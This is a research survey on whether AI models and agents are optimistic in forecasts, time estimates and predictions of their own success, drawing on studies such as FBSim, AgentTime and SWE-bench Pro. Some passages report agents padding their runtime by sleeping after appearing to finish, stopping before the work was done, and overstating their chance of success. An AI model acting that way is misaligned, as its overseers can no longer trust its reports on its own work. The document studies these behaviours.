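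The numbers had no meaning attached, so none of this is optimism. The series were also above zero about as often as below, so the errors from extrapolation cancel in the average.

### Overshooting in a strategy game

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied extrapolation in a richer setting. Its benchmark, FBSim, uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. AI players play a game, the researchers freeze it partway, and a language model reads a report of about 350 lines on each empire's money, land, cities and technology. The model forecasts quantities, such as an empire's treasury, at seven later points. Each forecast consists of five figures, ranging from one with a 10 per cent chance of being too high to one with a 90 per cent chance.

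More capable models forecast better at the nearest horizon, where the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always did better. At the furthest horizon, more capable models tended to forecast worse than less capable ones. The correlation there was −0.42 across 28 models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strong to negligible. This correlation compares models with one another at a single horizon, so it does not measure how wrong their forecasts were or in which direction.

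Most of the loss in accuracy came from the highest of the five figures. More capable models raised that figure in line with an empire's growth but left the lowest figure roughly unchanged. Growth in the game often ends abruptly, and in 91 per cent of the simulated worlds the treasury fell by more than 40 per cent from its peak.

The scoring rule penalises such overshoots heavily. Its penalty on the highest figure is a tenth of the overshoot when the figure is too high, and nine tenths of the shortfall when it is too low. If a treasury ends at 100, a figure of 200 receives a penalty of 10 points and a figure of 10,000 receives 990. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the treasury will exceed 150, the worst possible Brier score is 1, however far the model overshot. More capable models did better overall on FBSim's yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. Benchmarks made up of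 yes-or-no questions would therefore miss this fault.

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure, introduced between day 70 and day 149, cut transmission by 30 to 70 per cent. The models were given 60 days of the rise and forecast up to 210 days further. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better when the series grew in a straight line before dropping (+0.61). A sudden drop therefore makes more capable models do worse only if the growth before it accelerates.

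### Why overshooting an epidemic is not optimism

If a model forecasts a million infections and a thousand occur, the signed error is negative, because fewer infections are better and the forecast was worse than the outcome. Calling this pessimism would be too strong, because the models were given unlabelled numbers, with nothing to show whether they counted infections or sales.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices after 2005 and consumer prices during hyperinflation. A forecast that is too high looks optimistic to a homeowner when it is about house prices, but pessimistic to everyone when it is about hyperinflation. If one tendency produces both errors, whether it looks like optimism or pessimism depends on which series the researchers chose, and they chose these three because the trend was known to have broken.

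Their measles data do not have that problem. The researchers used all 1,339 usable state-level seasons in the American records from 1928 to 1962 and showed the models the first 12 weeks of each. At 16 weeks ahead, the correlation between capability and accuracy was again −0.42. But the typical forecast was far too favourable because it predicted too few cases. Averaged across the models, only 10 per cent of the actual case counts fell below the median forecast, when half should have.

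Most of the measles forecasts were too low, and so too hopeful, but some of the more capable models made forecasts that were so far too high that those errors dominated their scores. The same models would therefore look optimistic if we counted the errors in each direction, but could look pessimistic if we averaged them. The histories also stop early in the rise, before the seasonal peak, so any forecaster who projects growth cautiously will come out too low.

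In the strategy game, the median forecast was also slightly too low. At the furthest horizon, 44 per cent of outcomes fell below it, when half should have. More money and land are good for an empire, so low forecasts in the game were pessimistic. Both results cover only long horizons, so they don't show whether the error grew as forecasts reached further ahead.

If models were optimistic about epidemics, telling them that the numbers were infections should lower their forecasts, and the effect should grow with horizon. Merrill and colleagues ran part of this test. When they named the country and the start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. When they told the models that the measles counts came from a communicable disease, the reversal at 20 weeks weakened from −0.50 to −0.08. These correlations again describe which models were more accurate, so they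 don't show how far the label moved the forecasts, or whether it moved them more at long horizons. The label would also lower forecasts made without any optimism, because it implies that the outbreak will end.

Knowing about an event did not always help models forecast it. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests, but telling them the country and period did not weaken the reversal. In forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, then wrote "But following the trend" and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

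Post-training seems to strengthen this tendency. Merrill and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 100 artificial epidemics and counted the series in which the post-trained version's error was at least ten times the base model's.

| Steps ahead | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 27% | 51% |
| 210 | 41% | 63% |

Almost no series with straight-line growth showed such an increase. The difference between the two versions reflects all of Meta's post-training, not just preference training. Because the numbers had no labels, this is evidence that post-training increases extrapolation, but it doesn't show whether post-training makes forecasts more optimistic.

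### Signed errors in economic forecasts

Economic quantities are easier to sort into good and bad, and a few studies report whether the forecasts were too high or too low. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini play the participants in a long-running American survey, using their real education, employers and job titles. The model forecast more than 20 variables for the current quarter and each of the next four. It was often more accurate than the human panel, especially further ahead.

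Hansen and colleagues plotted signed errors one and four quarters ahead, but for only four survey dates. These were the first survey in their data, the latest with a known outcome, and one each from the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. A forecaster who fails to predict a recession will look optimistic four quarters ahead, and crises are far more common among these four dates than they normally are.

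The model's forecasts could also reflect any optimism in the human panel's, because each prompt included the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. Accuracy fell drastically when the researchers removed them. Measuring the model's own optimism would require the forecasts it made without the human ones.

In one study, a model's long-range forecasts of inflation were too gloomy. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the Bank of England's household survey for February 2023. Each prompt described a real respondent and gave recent price rises, including 17 per cent for food and 88 per cent for energy. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in prices. The table gives the model's and the households' average estimates of annual inflation at the time and in later periods.

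| | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with recent price rises | 10.8% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5, without them | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Households | 8.6% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

News of the surge raised the model's five-year-ahead inflation forecast by more than two percentage points. Households expected inflation to fall further than the model did. Consumer price inflation was 2.4 per cent in the financial year 2024–25, about two years after the survey, so the model's two-year forecast was roughly three points too high, a signed error of about −3. The prompts used a slightly broader price index. Britain's official forecasters forecast inflation too low at almost the same time.

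The model was imitating British households, who are not professional forecasters, but it was gloomier than they were at every horizon. Extrapolation from the latest news, which was bad, easily explains this. A general tendency to expect better outcomes further ahead does not, though strong extrapolation could have hidden such a tendency.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the error changes with the horizon. In its simulated markets, models traded an asset and forecast its price at four horizons, and the researchers tested whether each agent's average error differed from zero. GPT-3.5 agents' average errors did at every horizon. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of agents with a detectable bias rose as the horizon lengthened, as it did for people.

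The share counts errors in either direction, so this is evidence of growing bias but not of growing optimism. Besides, a high price is good news only for traders who hold the asset. The test may also exaggerate the trend, because forecasts several periods ahead overlap. A single surprise causes errors in several consecutive forecasts, so a standard test that treats them as independent will find bias too often at long horizons.

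Models can also be too optimistic when forecasting only a short time ahead. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four agents estimated American economic statistics shortly before their official release. All four predicted that industrial production would grow in March, but it shrank, and all four overestimated February's orders for durable goods. One agent estimated fourth-quarter growth at 4.24 per cent, compared with an economists' consensus of 2.8 per cent and a first official figure of 1.4 per cent.

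These are examples of the agents' worst misses, so we can't infer much from them about the average error. But they show that a model may be just as optimistic about figures due out tomorrow as about distant events, so an overly optimistic long-range forecast is weak evidence that optimism grows with the forecast horizon.

### ForecastBench and the parity dispute

The best-known comparison of models with people cannot settle this question either. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

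Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had argued earlier in the year that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones were still pending. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the dispute, but the benchmark's dates support it on this point. *ForecastBench* generates one of its two kinds of question, dataset questions, from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. These questions ask for outcomes 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. The benchmark began in 2024, so even its earliest three-year forecasts won't resolve until 2027.

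New systems have a much shorter record. They join the main leaderboard 50 days after they enter, when only their 7-day and 30-day dataset questions can have resolved. Cassi's leading entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name. If that is when it entered, none of its 90-day forecasts had come due by the end of July.

The long-range questions from markets have a different weakness, because *ForecastBench* scores forecasts against the crowd's current estimate until the questions resolve. If the crowd is too optimistic about the distant future, a model that is equally optimistic will score well.

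There is evidence that models copy the market prices they are given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026) re-examined the resolved market questions in August and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by *ForecastBench* did worse than the price they had received. After accounting for the number of forecasters, none beat the price by more than chance would explain, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A model that repeats the market price has the market's signed error at every horizon, so we can't learn from its score what error it would make without the price.

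Even the claim of parity rests on an indirect comparison. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that they and the latest models answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of each set of questions. That may be good enough for ranking overall accuracy, but an adjusted Brier score still doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

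### Questions that resolve early

Waiting for the first long-range questions to resolve would create a new problem. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within five years. Each event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, spread evenly over the period, so 8 happen each year. A well-calibrated forecaster gives each event 40 per cent.

After one year, 8 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". A question can resolve "no" only once the five years are over. The forecaster gave these 8 events a 40 per cent chance, so its forecasts look 60 points too low.

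| Time of scoring | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Signed error if the events are good | Signed error if they are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 8 | 0 | −60 | +60 |
| After 3 years | 24 | 0 | −60 | +60 |
| After the deadline | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Before the deadline, the same forecaster seems far too pessimistic about good events and far too optimistic about bad ones, but neither impression lasts once the deadline arrives. More questions would not help, because the only ones that resolve early are those where the event happened. Real optimism can be hidden in the same way. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent to good events with a 40 per cent chance is 20 points too optimistic, but after a year will look 40 points too pessimistic, because all the events scored by then will have happened.

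Sorting forecasts by the time until each question resolved creates the opposite illusion. Suppose the same 100 questions have all resolved, and every forecast was 40% and made on the first day. The 40 events that happened did so within the five years, so their forecasts count as shorter-range, and each was 60 points too low. The questions about the 60 events that did not happen resolved at the deadline, so their forecasts count as five-year forecasts, and each was 40 points too high. If the events are good, the well-calibrated forecaster seems pessimistic at short range and optimistic at long range.

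This would make optimism appear to increase with horizon even if it didn't. Prophet Arena sorts its forecasts by time to resolution, so anyone who classified its errors as favourable or unfavourable would have to separate the markets that can close early from those with a fixed end. For questions with a deadline, horizon should be measured as the time to the deadline, which the forecaster knows in advance, to avoid this problem. Scoring also has to wait until every question in the batch has reached its deadline.

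The dataset questions in *ForecastBench* avoid both illusions, because each asks about a fixed date and resolves on that date whether the answer is yes or no. They also ask about the same series at every horizon. Some of those series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflict, have an obvious good direction. Forecasts up to a year ahead have now begun to resolve, so researchers could take existing forecasts, sort those series by whether a rise is good or bad, keep the sign of each error, and calculate the slope of the error from 7 days to a year.

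## Do AI agents underestimate how long work will take?

AI agents mostly overestimate their own running time, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. However, the agents were tested largely on tasks that last minutes and involve no waiting for other people. Estimates of task length are easier to check for optimism than forecasts of events, because the outcome is known as soon as the work ends. Finishing sooner is also almost always better, so an estimate that is too short is optimistic.

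### The planning fallacy in people

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on 37 psychology students in Ontario who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned the students to ask when they would submit, and the course coordinator recorded when they did.

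The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30 per cent met their own prediction. The ratio of those two averages gives a signed error of +0.49 on the logarithmic scale for durations. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger. The interviewer also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They answered 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

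Buehler and colleagues think people make this error because they imagine how the current task will go and give little thought to how long earlier tasks took. In a later experiment, the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the bias disappeared. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time.

The length of the task also matters. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed or time taken*, explains that people overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate how long large ones take, which is a positive optimism slope. But Fradera also describes research by Torleif Halkjelsvik and colleagues in Oslo that instead asked people how much they would get done in a fixed time. People expected to be less productive over a long period than over a short one.

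A tendency to give estimates near the middle of the range would explain both results. It would make estimates of how long a long job takes too short, which is optimistic, and estimates of how much gets done in a long period too small, which is pessimistic. The human pattern is therefore weak evidence that people become more optimistic about longer work.

### Why adding up the steps gives too short a plan

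A plan can underestimate the total time even if every estimate in it is reasonable. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the planner gives each step its median time of one hour, so that it is as likely to take longer as to take less. A step can finish at most an hour early, but it can overrun by much more than an hour.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe this. If the median is m and the logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, the average time is

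m × e^(σ²/2)

With σ = 0.8, a step with a median of one hour takes between 27 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes about two thirds of the time. Its average is e^0.32, or 1.38 hours. The expected total for ten steps is the sum of their averages, 13.8 hours, but the plan adds their medians and allows only 10.

The table shows what happens to such plans as the number of steps grows, assuming that delays in different steps are independent.

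| Steps | Planned time | Expected time | Chance of overrunning | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1.4 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 10 hours | 13.8 hours | about 83% | +0.28 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 138 hours | over 99% | +0.32 |

Adding medians therefore makes estimates more optimistic as the number of steps grows, but mostly over the first ten steps. The error rises by 0.28 between one step and ten, and by 0.04 between ten and a hundred. Optimism that kept growing across very long projects would need another cause. If the steps share a source of delay, such as a slow computer, the expected total stays at 13.8 hours but the chance of an overrun moves back towards 50 per cent.

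Adding up estimates for each step can also make a plan too long. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that professionals with estimating experience gave totals that were inconsistent with their estimates for the parts. They point out that only average outcomes can safely be added. In this example, a cautious planner might allow 2.8 hours for each step, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the step takes longer. Ten steps then add up to 28 hours, although the whole job has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than about 19. Whether an agent's plan is too short or too long may depend on which kind of estimate it uses for each step.

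### Timing the agents

In 2024, Malberg and colleagues tested language models for the planning fallacy by asking each model, in the role of a manager, what percentage of time to allocate to a project. A second version of the question added how far similar projects had overrun. If the model changed its answer too little, they counted that as a sign of the fallacy. They did not time any work, because they considered it infeasible to use true completion times.

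That test measures how models respond to bad news and cannot show whether their estimates are too short. A model had no reason to raise its first answer if that answer already allowed for overruns, and could not raise it if it was already 100 per cent, the top of the scale. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also long out of date.

The missing durations are easy to collect when agents do the work themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to programming, editing presentations and machine learning research. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, each in its developer's own agent software. In one session, the agent read the task and estimated how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, it did the task with no time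 limit while a hidden timer measured the run.

The signed errors and optimism slopes in this table are calculated from the published ratios and fitted slopes.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Typical forecast ÷ runtime | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
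| Signed error | −1.10 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Fitted slope β (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Optimism slope (95% interval) | +0.25 (−0.02 to +0.51) | −0.28 (−0.67 to +0.07) | +0.25 (+0.02 to +0.51) |

On average, all three agents overestimated how long their work would take. Their median forecasts were identical, so Sol's error seems to be larger because it worked faster than the other two. Runtime also depends on how fast the company's servers generate text, which an agent has little way of knowing in advance.

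Individual forecasts were much less reliable than these averages suggest. Astra's forecasts were 1.4 times too long on average, but a typical one was off by a factor of 2.9 in either direction. About a third were accurate or too short. Someone relying on a single estimate could easily get one that is far too short.

### Does the overestimate shrink as tasks get longer?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and runtimes:

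log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime)

If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the work, so an agent that forecasts twice the true time for a five-minute task also forecasts twice the true time for a five-hour one. If β is below 1, forecasts grow more slowly than the work, so overestimates shrink as tasks get longer and eventually become underestimates. The optimism slope is (1 − β) × ln 10 per tenfold increase in runtime.

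Fable's β of 0.89 means that its forecasts fall by about 22 per cent relative to its runtimes with each tenfold increase in length. The confidence interval only just excludes 1. Sol has the same β, but its interval includes 1, and Astra's forecasts may grow faster than its runtimes. So only Fable's forecasts become detectably more optimistic as tasks get longer. Within the range of most of these tasks, Fable still overestimates its runtimes, but by less as tasks get longer.

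Extending Fable's line shows where the pessimism would run out. At its typical task length, its forecasts are 1.3 times too long. For a task x times longer, the ratio becomes 1.3 ÷ x^0.11, which equals 1 when

x = 1.3^(1/0.11) ≈ 11

If Fable's typical task is about as long as its median run of 13 minutes, the line predicts forecasts that are too short for tasks longer than just under two and a half hours. For Sol, the same calculation predicts forecasts that are too short only for tasks more than about 22,000 times its typical length.

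These crossing points are very uncertain. Fable's would come at about three times its typical length if its β were 0.78, the lower end of its interval, and at about 250 billion times that length if β were 0.99, the upper end. Few tasks were long enough to check the prediction. Half of Fable's runs took less than 13 minutes, and when the researchers asked agents to work for set periods, only four of the 222 tasks had periods longer than 8.3 hours. Fable gave no number for six tasks and forecast zero minutes for two others.

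Noise could produce the whole effect. Suppose Fable's forecasts really are proportional to each task's average runtime. A single run may be faster or slower than that average for reasons no forecast could anticipate. The slow runs make their tasks look long and the forecasts look too short, while the fast runs do the opposite. This pulls the fitted β down from 1 to

V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the tasks' average runtimes and N the variance between runs of the same task, both in logarithms.

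N has to be only 11 per cent of the total for β to fall to 0.89. If measured runtimes differ across tasks by a typical factor of 4.5, repeated runs of one task need to differ by a typical factor of only about 1.6, which is plausible. On one science question, Fable took 3.8, 1.4 and 2.2 minutes when asked to work for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so the variation had little to do with the requested time. Averaging several runs of each task would remove most of the problem. Studies of people have the same problem if they sort tasks by how long the work actually took.

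The slope was far steeper in an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recreate existing programs. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its actual times averaged 85, while GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its actual times averaged 17.5. The fitted β was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to optimism slopes of about +1.7 and +1.9. An agent that gives nearly the same forecast every time will be too pessimistic about short jobs and too optimistic about long ones.

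Those slopes are not directly comparable with the later ones. The programs came from a single benchmark, so their lengths probably varied less and noise mattered more. The agents also gave their forecasts at the start of the run, which may have affected how long they worked. Agents can adjust their pace to a target. When the researchers asked Astra to work for a set time, 63 per cent of its runs ended within 5 per cent of the requested time, and in a few it slept after appearing to finish. The main forecasting test uses separate sessions for the forecast and the work, so an agent cannot make its own forecast come true.

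Sol already overestimated how long the work would take, and its estimates increased further when the researchers let it read a program's documentation and then try the program out.

### Stopping before the work is done

An agent can take less time than it forecast by giving up early, because *AgentTime* measures the time until the agent stops, even if the work is incomplete. When recreating programs, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes and scored 82.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8 per cent. If Sol needed another hour to match that score, a 90-minute forecast would have been accurate for the full work but three times as long as the recorded run.

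This probably explains only some of the overestimates. In the experiment with set working times, the longest period for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same with both periods for nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher with the longer one for about a quarter. More time usually didn't help, though the unchanged scores include tasks that the agent failed both times, which may have needed even longer. How well agents predict whether they will succeed is a separate question from how well they predict how long they will run.

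### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks, which included writing a trivial program, summarising text and answering questions, took between 1 and 90 seconds.

The main finding, that models overestimate durations by four to seven times, applies only to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two smaller open models were too optimistic, with estimates that were usually too low. The median ratio of estimated to actual duration was 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, for signed errors of about +0.60 and +0.25.

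OLMo's error also changed direction with difficulty. Its estimates were 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks, but only 0.69 times for hard tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones, so the signed error moved from −0.58 to +0.94. This is not strong evidence of growing optimism, because OLMo's estimates had essentially no correlation with how long the tasks took (−0.06). Estimates that do not track actual duration tend to be too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, whether or not the model is optimistic.

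GPT-5's estimates followed actual duration to some extent, with a correlation of 0.55. It seems to have relied on how difficult a task looked. Garikaparthi made 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and in nine of them GPT-5 wrongly predicted that the harder task would take longer.

He also tested six jobs that required tools, such as debugging a project and building a web page. The estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, which could mean they were too long or too short. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that jobs that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. So a model that overestimates how long short answers take may still underestimate the time for work with many steps, at least in hindsight.

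### Do models quote human durations?

Training text has plenty of information about how long people take to write a program or summarise a report, but very little about how long a particular model takes on a particular server. Garikaparthi therefore suggests that models learn typical durations from text but have no experience of their own speed. A model that answers with a human duration will overestimate whenever it works faster than a person.

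Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this explanation by varying the worker named in the question. Across 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable gave estimates about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only about 10 per cent, so sensitivity to wording alone does not explain the effect.

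The models were therefore not simply repeating human durations, though neither expected to be faster than a person on short tasks. On long tasks, they expected to be about ten times faster. In an extreme case, Fable estimated that recreating LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

This suggests that models start from how long a task would take a person and reduce that estimate only when the task is large. Consistent with this, self-forecasts in the same early studies were closest to actual runtimes on the longer tasks. Asking for estimates in minutes could also have inflated the short ones, because a model that answers in whole numbers and avoids zero will give at least one minute for a task that takes 20 seconds.

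Even models' estimates of how long tasks take humans can be wrong. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 example durations as a guide and asked how many minutes an expert would need for tasks in two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition problems, both models ranked the problems roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the time. The paper compared their estimates with how long the first successful solution took in the competition. An ordinary expert would probably take longer, so the models' real overestimate may be smaller.

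For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the researchers had only broad categories for how long each problem would take a person, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates of this human work were again pulled towards the middle. They covered too narrow a range and did not separate the longer categories well.

When asked directly for a time, the models made poor use of the task descriptions. Liu and colleagues got better estimates by inferring each task's difficulty from which models succeeded at it, then converting difficulty into human time using tasks with known durations. On Cybench, 92.3 per cent of these estimates were between half and twice the actual time.

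If models learn how long tasks take from text about people, pretraining makes their forecasts of their own runtime more pessimistic for work they do faster than people, whereas hopeful projections in the training text should make forecasts more optimistic. There is no reason to expect this added pessimism in forecasts of how long people will take to do something, such as build a bridge.

### What agents can learn from earlier runs

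The planning fallacy, strictly defined, requires a forecaster to know that similar work overran. An agent in a new session doesn't remember its earlier runs unless someone gives it a record of them. Its underestimates would be optimistic, but it may be making them because it doesn't know about past overruns, not because it fails to use that knowledge.

Agents can estimate how long their past work took accurately if they have the records. After Sol finished 23 tasks, its estimates of how long they had taken were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the transcripts, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. A developer could therefore give an agent a log of its previous forecasts and runtimes, much as Buehler and colleagues made students use their own histories. It is unknown whether this would correct the agents' forecasts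 as it did the students'.

Agents can also update their estimates while they work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite *BAGEN*, a 2026 benchmark by Lin and colleagues that tests how well agents estimate the resources they still need and whether they warn that a task is unlikely to finish within its budget. Repeated estimates could show how the error changes as a task nears its end. But a budget is not the same as a duration, since an agent can stay within its allowance of tool calls while waiting a week for a reply.

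### Projects that wait for other people

The agents in *AgentTime* worked in isolated computer environments and did not need anyone to approve a design or deliver a part, whereas human projects often do. Montreal planned a retractable stadium roof for the 1976 Olympics but did not get it until 1989, after economic problems, strikes and other construction delays, according to Buehler and colleagues. The students' 55.5 days were calendar days, which include time they spent on other things, so they are not directly comparable with an agent's running time.

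Leaving out waits can make a time estimate far too low. Suppose each of ten one-hour steps has a one-in-ten chance of needing a reviewer who takes 24 hours to respond. The work takes ten hours, but the expected total is 34 hours, and there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one wait. A one-step job would usually have no wait, so the omission would often go unnoticed in short jobs and become obvious in long ones.

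Agentic planning could cause optimism that grows with the forecast horizon only if agents left out this kind of delay, which tests of their own runtime barely measure. Garikaparthi notes that models have no basis for estimating how long tools, other agents or users will take to respond. An agent that allows 15 minutes for a 10-minute programming task could still write an overly optimistic schedule for a six-month construction project, because it would be drawing on different information.

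To find out, researchers would have to compare models' schedules or software project estimates with when the real projects finished. The model should see only what the original planners knew, and the projects should have ended after its training cutoff. The sample should also include abandoned and unfinished projects. Leaving them out would make the schedules look more accurate than they were, just as leaving out the four unfinished theses made the students look less optimistic.

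## Do AI agents overestimate their chance of finishing long tasks?

AI agents usually overestimate their chance of finishing a task, by 30 percentage points or more in several studies. It is much less certain that the overestimate grows as tasks get longer. Few studies compare tasks of different lengths, and the answer can depend on whether optimism is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

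### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that take an agent up to about 15 minutes. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a final version, the researchers told the second agent to search the patch for bugs before answering.

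| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After searching it for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Researchers usually call the gap between estimate and success rate overconfidence, but this report calls it optimism about success, because the estimate is higher than the success rate. With 100 tasks, the success rates have standard errors of four or five percentage points, so chance cannot explain gaps of 30 points or more.

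The paper's headline figure, that agents succeed 22 per cent of the time but predict 77 per cent, is based on Gemini's estimate after reading the patch. Before starting, Gemini was even more optimistic, putting its chance of success at about 99 per cent, which was 77 points too high.

All three models' estimates of success fell during the work, and Claude's ended up ten percentage points too low. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drops were not responses to the models' own mistakes. The estimates rose again when the models read the finished patch, with Claude's going from 17 to 61 per cent. The prompts probably explain much of this, because the prompt during the work told the model to look for signs of confusion, while the one afterwards presented a complete and plausible piece of code.

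Searching for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it became more cautious without getting better at spotting failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling corrected its ordinary estimates more effectively than the bug search did. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for patches that failed. This suggests they found some real faults, but so few patches succeeded that the difference could be due to chance.

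### Learning from failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short, single-step Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the researchers warned in the prompt that failing would be a very serious mistake. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated less, but the researchers found no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

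In their second experiment, models received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the models could see the results of their earlier attempts. The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one with perfect judgement would earn $4.50.

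By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. At the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50 per cent.

This comes closer to the planning fallacy than the tests of running time do, because the models had access to their own record. But eight results are not much evidence. A sensible forecaster who started with an 80 per cent chance of success, and weighted that estimate as heavily as ten earlier attempts, would still be at 67 per cent after four failures in eight. The models' first estimates were also bound to look too high, because the models had no information that half of the problems had been chosen because models failed them.

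### Does the optimism fade as the end gets closer?

If agents are more optimistic about work that is further off, their estimates of their chance of finishing a task should start too high and fall towards the actual success rate as less work remains.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite for some models in their third experiment. Ten models worked on 499 of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more optimistic on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less optimistic.

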